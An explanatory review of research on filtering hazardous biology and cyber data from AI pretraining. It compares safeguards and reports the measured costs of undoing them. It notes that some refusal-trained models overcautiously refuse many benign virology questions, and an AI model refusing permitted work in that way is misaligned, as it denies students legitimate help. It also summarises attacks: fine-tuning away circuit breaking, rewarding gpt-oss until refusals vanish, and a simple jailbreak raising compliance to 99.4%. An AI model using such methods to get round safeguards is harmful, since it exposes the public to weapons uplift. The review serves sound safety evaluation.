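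According to the researchers, the result is good because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which does not require understanding medicine. As this explanation would predict, filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A filtered model may therefore learn to refuse a whole subject but struggle to refuse only its dangerous parts.

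Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* for keeping the hazardous knowledge and controlling when a model uses it. Their method, token inoculation, further trains a finished model on WMDP's hazardous papers, with a special marker before each sentence automatically scored as hazardous. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them when it is absent. The company that runs the model never adds the marker to ordinary users' requests.

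In a 14-billion-parameter model, token inoculation lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. The average score on harmless questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9%, but it also cut the harmless score to 47.9%, largely because the model refused harmless questions too.

Lee and colleagues measure how selective the refusals are by comparing the refusal rates for benign and hazardous questions:

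$$\text{Selectivity}=1-\frac{r_{\text{benign}}}{r_{\text{hazardous}}}$$

A selectivity score of 1 means that the model refuses only hazardous questions, and 0 means that it refuses hazardous and benign questions equally often. When the models had to write their own answers, the one trained with token inoculation refused 87.9% of hazardous questions and 30.1% of benign virology questions, a selectivity of 0.66. The one given ordinary refusal training refused 94.7% of the hazardous questions and 48.2% of the benign ones, a selectivity of 0.49. Token inoculation was more selective, but the model still refused enough benign questions to frustrate a virology student.

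To test whether knowledge improves refusal, the researchers randomly varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. This is reasonable evidence of a link, but training a model on wrong answers may do more than reduce its knowledge. For instance, it could make it harder for the model to learn the difference between the two kinds of question.

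Lee and colleagues compared token inoculation with refusal training and with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. They did not compare it with pretraining on filtered data, so their results don't show that it is better than filtering. The inoculated model keeps all its knowledge of hazardous biology, so the method suits only closed models whose developer controls the marker and the weights.

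The experiments suggest that a model needs little knowledge of a subject to refuse all questions about it, but more to refuse only the hazardous ones. Selective refusal matters less if a filtered model has nothing useful to reveal, unless the model can look things up. Wrong answers can still be harmful. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a model answered 91% of hazardous questions incorrectly after unlearning, yet at least one of three automated judges found usable hazardous detail in 14% of its responses. Nobody has reported the same measurement for a model with filtered pretraining data.

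### From small models and medicine to large models and weapons

The largest model with a publicly known size in these three filtering studies has 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered version passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test. That version reached 53%, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text. Their models handled only text and did not have the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

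So far, filtering has become more effective as models have grown. Rathi and Radford saw this in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends the range to 5 billion and includes virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, which are closer to real hazards than general medicine. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

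The trend could still reverse. Rathi and Radford point out that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Larger models generally learn more from each example, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether they will need more extensive filtering. A model of 5 billion parameters is too small to settle this.

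The results also depend on the choice of proxy subject. Medicine is a broad field with its own vocabulary, so a classifier can find most medical text, and removing it deprives a model of much related text. The knowledge that worries biosecurity experts is a narrow part of biology, described in much the same words as vaccine research. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering has produced durable results for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for niche scientific topics.

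## Experiments that try to restore what filtering removed

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the material its developer filtered out. A filter's value therefore depends on how much data, money and skill it takes to put the missing knowledge back. Researchers have measured this by trying to restore that knowledge in their own filtered models, both language models and protein models.

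### Fine-tuning on the missing papers

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on WMDP's hazardous papers. Each run went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusted the model's weights after a small batch of text. These papers, some of which had supplied the test questions, were close to ideal training data for an attacker.

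The researchers ran the same attack on models with circuit breaking. This safeguard trains a finished model to respond to hazardous text with scrambled internal activity, while leaving its response to other text unchanged. Earlier comparisons had found it to be one of the hardest post-training safeguards to undo. Before any fine-tuning, it worked about as well as filtering, with slightly better results on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse results when the options were hidden.

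O'Brien and colleagues report that a little fine-tuning undid circuit breaking and returned the model to the unfiltered model's level on the hazardous questions. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough, so someone adapting the model for a harmless purpose could remove the safeguard by accident. The same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models' scores.

The hazardous papers raised the filtered models' scores, but later accounts disagree about how far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, says the models "remained resistant" after 10,000 steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) says that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, which implies that the attack eventually succeeded. The first account is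 closer to the original results. All the models improved, but the filtered ones were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one at the end, "well below" it in O'Brien's words.

The choice of comparison may explain some of the disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues seem to have fine-tuned the unfiltered model as well, which would have raised its score. A filtered model could then have reached the unfiltered model's original score and still scored below the fine-tuned unfiltered model.

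Another attack directly altered the models' internal activity. It was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test, but not when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at guessing. They also tested toxicity-filtered models, which were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

### A smaller advantage in medicine

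Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers and counted how many tokens each needed to predict unseen medical text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to respond to medical text with random internal activity. The results are for models with 1.8 billion parameters.

| Method | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to unlearning |
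|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Removing medical documents | 1.5 |
| Loss masking of medical tokens | 3 |
| Removing medical tokens | 13 |

Before the attack, the unlearned model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it closed most of the gap almost immediately. Document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues also used, took only 1.5 times as much text to undo as unlearning. Only token removal exceeded a factor of ten, although Maiwald and colleagues cite this study as evidence that filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more computation to undo than safeguards added after training.

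The two teams probably reached different results partly because they measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but answering O'Brien and colleagues' questions requires specific facts. In an extreme example from a similar medical experiment, Glarou and Jaggi filtered out a fifth of the training corpus. A filtered model with about a billion parameters still matched the unfiltered model's predictions after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. So little text is unlikely to have replaced all the missing medical knowledge.

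### Why Evo 2 and ESM3-open exclude viruses

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters, and in the process it learns patterns that help researchers design drugs and interpret mutations. Genome models learn similarly from DNA. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and the models are easier to modify than leading chatbots because they are much smaller.

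*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* raises the concern that someone could misuse a genome model to generate the genome of a virus that infects people. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. This made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little change for other proteins. Anyone who wanted the missing knowledge would have to add it to the published weights.

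*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for whether such exclusions are effective. It measures how well a genome model predicts sequences, virulence and the effects of mutations. Scale AI, which took part in the research, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculations) and that common techniques can recover it. If so, testing only the model's final output could make the model seem safer than it is.

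*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black and colleagues) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data, and some of its dual-use abilities improved. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed if it had been trained on those genomes originally, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost ability came back.

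### Filtering viral proteins from ESM-2

Maiwald and colleagues, more than half of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same models. They used the design of ESM-2, an older protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For training data, they started with a public collection of about 49.5 million protein sequences and removed progressively larger groups from it.

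| Material removed | Sequences | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect people | 56,000 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 131,000 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 435,000 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins and similar non-viral ones | 2.36 million | 4.8% |

In one test, a model ranks mutations by their effect on a protein. It scores 1 if its ranking agrees perfectly with laboratory measurements and 0 if there is no relationship. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. It had no clear effect in smaller models.

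Filtering had more effect on larger models because it removed most of the improvement on viral proteins that came with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered version's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered version's rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (95% interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, both versions improved by about 0.23.

The researchers also trained a simple predictor on the activity of the models' hidden layers to identify which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the predictor's accuracy on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and slightly raised it on other proteins. Some of the knowledge was therefore missing inside the model as well as in its output, though most of this ability survived.

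Filtering mainly reduced performance on one virus family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the increase in errors when predicting hidden amino acids, and they were the only family with a clear drop on the mutation test. They were also the family that the unfiltered models handled best. A filter can only remove abilities that a model would otherwise have acquired, and ESM-2 is weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, so the same filter might remove more from a better model.

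Broader filters worked better, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest and damaged predictions of viral proteins about 1.6 times as much. Even the broadest filter barely affected predictions of non-viral proteins.

### What it cost to restore the protein models

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the 435,000 viral proteins to undo the filter. They counted an ability as recovered when the model matched the unfiltered version of the same size. The following costs are for models trained with the broadest filter and assume a high-end chip costs $4 per hour.

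| Parameters | Predicting hidden amino acids | Predicting the effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. The figures for hidden amino acids come from a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. At 650 million parameters, restoring predictions for human viruses on biosecurity control lists cost only about $4 to $6. Recovery made the models slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones.

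The cost of recovery grew faster than model size. Restoring the ability to predict hidden amino acids cost roughly 30 to 80 times as much in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 150 million, although the larger model is only 20 times the size. If that trend continued, restoring a model 100 times larger than the 3-billion-parameter one might cost tens of thousands of dollars. This extrapolation is speculative because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once. Rathi and Radford's experiments also showed the opposite pattern, with larger language models needing fine-tuning text equal to a smaller share of their training data, while larger protein models needed a larger share. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one type of attack, and others may be cheaper.

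Attackers would not need to undo a filter if they could download a comparable unfiltered model. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of biological AI models other than large language models.

### A large relative increase in a small cost

Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as orders of magnitude harder to undo than other safeguards, but also estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100. Both can be true because the other safeguards cost almost nothing to remove. The computing cost of fine-tuning is roughly:

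$$\text{Cost}\approx\frac{6ND}{uF}\times p$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens, $F$ the chip's peak speed, $u$ the share of that speed achieved in practice and $p$ the price per unit of time. For 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, $6ND$ is about $1.3\times10^{19}$ operations. A chip with a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations per second, running at a third of that, would need about 10 hours, which would cost $50 at $5 an hour. Removing a safeguard that lasts only 100 steps would cost about 50 cents. Filtering makes the attack 100 times as expensive as that, but almost anyone could afford either.

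Maiwald and colleagues' $50 estimate for reversing the language-model filter is the approximate cost of one of the attacks O'Brien and colleagues ran on it, and those attacks did not fully restore the missing performance. The estimate is therefore less certain than Maiwald and colleagues' own results for protein models, which recovered fully for $79 or less. Running the language-model attack ten times as long would still cost only about $500, but the attacker would be reusing the same papers, probably with less benefit each time.

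Neither dollar figure includes the cost of finding suitable data. Creating WMDP's papers and tests cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good fine-tuning data. Data on a genuinely hazardous subject could be harder to assemble because choosing it takes expertise. For protein models, this obstacle largely disappears because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases.

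The estimates also leave out skill. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code, chips and expertise to run thousands. But many people can't run even 100 without help. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models, and describes filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers rather than block them.

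Filtering should therefore work best against people who lack good data. Maiwald and colleagues see this as a reason to control access to hazardous data as well as to filter it. Their results offer some support, because when they removed data on only certain virus families, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others. This suggests that a model needs data on a family to become good at it, so an attacker without that data would have trouble restoring the ability.

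### Giving the model the missing text

Someone who has the right document may be able to put it in a filtered model's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 of the hazardous papers. They asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but when given it they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

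This test was easier than real use. It was like having a search engine that always finds the right passage, and the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract. The scores show that filtered models can still extract facts about biology from a text, but not whether they could combine several papers or work out why an experiment had failed.

Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the supplied abstracts, so it complemented filtering, which resists fine-tuning but can't stop a model from using information it is given. However, when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, no defence worked, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

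O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a model would add little, because a person with a search tool could read the documents directly. This may be true for experts, but it is less convincing for beginners, since most novices in the uplift trials failed their tasks even with a search engine, and they valued AI models mainly for explaining things.

For closed models, the ability to use supplied text could be an advantage. A developer could train one filtered model for all users and connect it to a restricted library only for trusted ones, such as vaccine researchers.

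Some protein models look up related sequences when they make a prediction, and these sequences might also make filtering less effective. Maiwald and colleagues warn of this possibility but did not test any such models.

### Whether a model could work out what was removed

When O'Brien announced the results online, several readers objected that a capable model might re-derive the missing knowledge by combining general chemistry and physics with hints from news stories and fiction. One reader argued that a developer could prevent this only by removing most of the science or weakening the model's general reasoning, which would make the model much less useful. Another added that a model can't be very intelligent if filtering keeps it ignorant so easily.

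This argument is strongest for knowledge that follows from general principles, which much of biology does not. Someone who knows chemistry well may still need an experiment to find out how a particular mutation affects a protein. A model that has never read the result would have to predict it or have someone run the experiment. Re-derivation therefore seems a greater concern for engineering problems than for detailed biological facts, although many hazardous subjects involve both.

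A model can learn from surprisingly little material. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French. Users could still get basic French out of it. But GPT-2 learned this French from text that a filter had missed, rather than deriving it from scratch.

The ESM-2 experiments provide more direct evidence. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, and on a separate set of viral tests it closed 33%. Permitted data therefore restored a substantial part of the missing ability. However, the unfiltered model gained even more from the same fine-tuning and remained 0.091 ahead. The filtered model may have become better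 at ranking mutations in general without learning much about viruses.

Other results suggest that re-derivation of the filtered knowledge has not been a major problem so far. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not help O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answer hazardous questions. In text and protein experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has grown with model size. If larger models were increasingly able to fill in the missing knowledge, the gap should have shrunk.

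These models were all far less capable than the leading models of 2026, and O'Brien and colleagues' models were not trained to reason at length. Their published tests also do not include indirect requests for hazardous information, which describe a desired effect instead of naming the subject. A better experiment would train a much larger model on filtered data, train it to reason at length, and test it on problems whose solutions were not in its training data.

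### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make filtering more durable by using some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject. Their method, DETER, alternates between two kinds of step. In simplified form:

$$\text{ordinary step: }\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla\ell_{\text{kept}}(\theta)$$

$$\text{suppression step: }\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\nabla\ell_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

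Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\eta$ for the size of an ordinary step and $\ell$ for the loss. An ordinary step reduces the loss on the text the filter kept. After every 50 ordinary steps, a suppression step increases the loss on removed documents that are clearly medical. The constant $c$ sets the strength of suppression.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on medical papers and recorded how many tokens each needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

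| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the attack took about 20 times as long with suppression as with document filtering alone. Suppression barely affected how well the model predicted general text. It hurt performance on biology somewhat more than document filtering alone did, but less than token filtering. Its advantage was smaller on medical questions, where the model with suppression scored about the same as the model with token filtering after a longer attack.

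An early version of the method shows why researchers need to try to undo a safeguard before judging it. Training algorithms keep a running record of recent adjustments to guide the next ones. In the early version, ordinary and suppression steps shared one record, and the model seemed far more ignorant of medicine at the end of pretraining. Nearly all of this extra ignorance disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. The shared record also made the model much worse at biology. Keeping separate records largely avoided this damage and generally made the suppression at least as hard to undo.

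Even with suppression, the attack on the largest model needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. Fine-tuning on that much would cost a few cents by the formula above. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these amounts are small and that the attack eventually undid every method they tested. Suppression's advantage grew with model size, but they did not test whether this continues beyond about a billion parameters or applies to hazardous subjects.

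### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Another approach is to train the model on hazardous examples but direct what it learns from them into a small set of reserved parameters, which the developer deletes before releasing the model. Shilov and colleagues proposed one such method in 2025, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes another.

Maiwald and colleagues point out that this method can produce both a full version and a public one, whereas a developer who relied on filtering would need to train two models. The method may also cope better with labelling errors. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model can store what it learns from it anywhere, but a model with reserved parameters may already keep related knowledge in them and add the new material there. Rathi and Radford describe this as an advantage the method could have in principle.

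Deleting the parameters does not stop an attacker with good data from fine-tuning the public version to teach it the subject again. Glarou and Jaggi leave a comparison of their method with that of Shilov and colleagues to future work, so it is unclear which would make this fine-tuning harder.

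## Results reported by developers and researchers who filter data

Leading AI companies have filtered the training data for models far larger than any in these experiments, but they have published much less about how they did it and how well it worked. The main cases are OpenAI's gpt-oss, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Only Moonshot has published scores for its model with and without the material it removed.

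### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b (about 117 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b (about 21 billion). According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company removed hazardous biosecurity material from their pretraining data by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. The model card doesn't describe how the filters work, how much text they removed or how often they make mistakes.

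OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size, its own researchers report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). This is a weaker measure than filtering, since the remaining half may cover many of the same facts.

Since anyone could alter the weights once they were published, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out beforehand how much harm an attacker could do with them. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. Rewarding gpt-oss-120b for answering dangerous questions cut its refusals to nearly zero. They then used expert-made data and WMDP's biology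 and chemistry questions to train it to solve biology problems with a web browser.

OpenAI wanted to know whether this fine-tuning would bring gpt-oss to the level it calls "High", at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its safety advisers concluded that it did not. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High, on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the others. On most of the tests, at least one open-weight model from another company already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, which could probably have scored higher if they had, so the study may overstate how much risk gpt-oss added.

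These results do not show what the filter achieved, because OpenAI did not attack an unfiltered version for comparison. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from the browser, through which the model could have found some of the text that the filter had removed. Wallace and colleagues did not try further pretraining on the removed documents, which is the most direct way to undo a filter, and they acknowledge that it might have made the model more capable.

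Wallace and colleagues came closest to testing data restriction when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests. OpenAI had halved the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they scored about the same on biology, so halving the data had no visible effect. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little from adding more biology text. That may be true of text that mostly repeats what the model has already learned, but it doesn't follow for the documents that the CBRN filter removed. The two models may also differ in other ways, and if o4-mini's data went through the same CBRN filter, the comparison doesn't test that filter at all.

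OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR, to review the attack. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published account. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests met, the exception being a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them. The thresholds matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the verdict seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, which is about finding errors in laboratory protocols.

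METR reviewed the method of attack, not the filter or the decision to release the model. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the hypothetical one, or well-meaning developers. As an example of the latter, METR describes a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. Such a company could undo a filter's effect for anyone who uses those weights, without intending harm.

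### Why Anthropic chose other safeguards

Most of what is known about Anthropic's use of filtering in Claude Opus 4 is second-hand. A participant in an online discussion of the company's approach said that Anthropic removed some CBRN material from the training data, hoping to keep the model below the capability level that triggers its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, but that the model did not end up clearly below that level. The participant gave no figures, but the account is consistent with Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under ASL-3.

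Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, later explained why the company had decided against relying on data filtering for chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that filtering's main advantage is that it would still work if someone tricked the model or stole its weights. But removing only material directly about such weapons had fairly small effects. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei expected that making it work would require removing so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen requests and answers, partly because it can update them when someone finds a new way around them.

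Wei's account sounds much less favourable than Anthropic's published 2025 experiment, in which filtering cut a small model's margin over chance on WMDP by about a third without significantly harming its other abilities. The two may be compatible, because a reduction of a third is encouraging in a first experiment but not enough for a company that needs to show that a capable model can't help build a weapon. According to the same participant in the discussion, Anthropic was asking whether filtering could keep future models below the ASL-3 level even when they had tools. If it couldn't, the company would need its classifiers anyway, and filtering would be an extra cost.

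O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, replied that he was glad Wei had shared this, but that people should not change their minds about filtering without more evidence. He wanted to know:

- how the loss of dangerous capability compared with the loss of legitimate knowledge in neighbouring subjects;
- whether Anthropic had used a simple list of blocked terms or a filter with several stages;
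- whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects;
- whether it had tried to repair any lost knowledge by fine-tuning on safe data;
- whether the tests were textbook-style questions or longer tasks that experts had designed for AI agents;
- whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

The answers could change the interpretation of Wei's claim about the harm to science. In O'Brien's project, replacing the removed documents with additional general biology material prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic did not try this, it may have overestimated the harm. But O'Brien's models were small and were evaluated with exam-style tests, so his results can't show whether a filter would restrain a model as capable as Opus 4.

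He also suggested a way for a closed developer to avoid much of the trade-off. It could pretrain a model on filtered data, offer that model to nearly everyone, and train a second version further on the removed material for registered biologists. This would work best if few legitimate users need the hazardous knowledge and most of the danger comes from the general public.

Another participant doubted that even a perfect filter would help, because an agent with a search engine can look up what it never learned. The developer would have to train the model not to do this or monitor its use, and if either worked reliably, the filter would be unnecessary. This is a good argument against relying on filtering in a closed model, but it holds only if the other safeguards work and stay in place. They may fail, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's classifiers, though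 a filter would still make that person's work somewhat harder.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

Moonshot AI's comparison is about computer security instead of biology. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as O'Brien's models, though it uses only about 104 billion for each token. Moonshot introduced it in October 2026 and later published the weights.

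As Moonshot scaled up this training, its model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's explanation that some of the improvement came from security material in the mid-training data, a more selective collection used after the main pretraining, and the rest from security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026), it did this to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

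Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with one made the same way but without the cuts. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the in-house test, which uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to exploit the flaw in an isolated environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, including one for a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek.

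| Model | Score | Tasks solved if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points. But the version without them had improved on Kimi K3 by 57.2 points, so removing the security data prevented only about a sixth of the improvement:

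$$\frac{90.5-81.0}{90.5-33.3}=\frac{9.5}{57.2}\approx 17\%$$

Even that figure is uncertain, because the test is probably very small. All four scores match what a test of 21 tasks would produce, in which case the released model solved two fewer tasks than the unfiltered one. If the two versions differed on only those two tasks, and chance decided which version solved each, the unfiltered version would come out ahead on both a quarter of the time. The cuts may well have had an effect, but this test can't establish its size.

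One reason the effect might be small is timing. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot apparently made the cuts after the main pretraining, when the model had probably already learned a good deal about security. Rathi and Radford found filtering far less effective when it began partway through training, so Moonshot's result is not a fair test of filtering a model's data from the beginning.

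The other is that exploiting software depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately preserved. The company believes that improving programming, debugging and work on long tasks automatically improves hacking. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss supports this. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, but its scores on harder ones barely rose. Most of its failures had little to do with security and came instead from poor time management, trouble with tools and abandoning promising ideas too soon. If such general skills limit a model, removing security data will limit its hacking only temporarily. Moonshot's test also supplies the source code and a hint, so scores may depend little on the knowledge that filtering is most likely to remove.

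The cuts did change the model's rank among open-weight models. It scored slightly below DeepSeek's model on this test and would have beaten it without the cuts. That meets Moonshot's standard, since an attacker could already download something at least as good, but the standard is weaker than making the model safe. If every developer releases models just behind the best available, each release adds little risk, but the capability available to attackers keeps rising.

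### What outsiders can check

Anyone can now download the released version from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that a simple attack raised this to as much as 99.4%. They tested the model's refusals, which are separate from the data cuts. Their result means that the main protection left against anyone who uses such an attack is the model's lack of knowledge or skill.

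Government agencies had tested the earlier Kimi K3 in a simulated attack on a computer network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the strongest open-weight model of June 2026 and 28.5 for leading US models. Running K3.1 Pro through the same exercise would show how much more capable it is than K3, but measuring the effect of the data cuts would require comparing it with a version trained without them, and Moonshot has released only the filtered one.

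Only developers can measure a filter's effect on a model of this size, because outsiders don't have the unfiltered version and can't afford to train one. If the weights are open, outsiders can try to restore the missing ability, as researchers did with the biological model Evo 2. Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard this would be for K3.1 Pro. Outsiders can't try this on a closed model such as Opus 4 without the company's help.

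Companies also choose what to publish. Moonshot designed the test on which it reported its result, and Wei gave no scores. His account is still useful evidence because a company has little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own safeguard, though it does have a reason to defend the one it chose. Companies could provide better evidence, without revealing much about their main products, by testing their filters on small models of several sizes and publishing the trend. Another participant in the discussion of Wei's post estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

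### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune a model on the missing material or give it the relevant documents. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution and that his own 2025 paper had been too optimistic. The paper had reported both weaknesses, but he later thought it should have presented filtering as a way to prevent a model from learning the material that does not protect the model once anyone can alter its weights.

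He has since changed his view of what a filtered model could do for an attacker, though his data stayed the same. He had argued that a model would add little for an attacker who already had the right documents, but he now thinks he generalised too much from the chatbots of 2025. He can write code himself, yet AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him enormously. An attacker with the right documents might likewise gain a great deal from a model that can act on them.

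This is one researcher's experience in programming, where an agent can run its own code to see whether it works. Biology has fewer such checks, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for novices. But those models were far weaker than the agents O'Brien describes, and his argument applies directly to cybersecurity, where the work is done on a computer.

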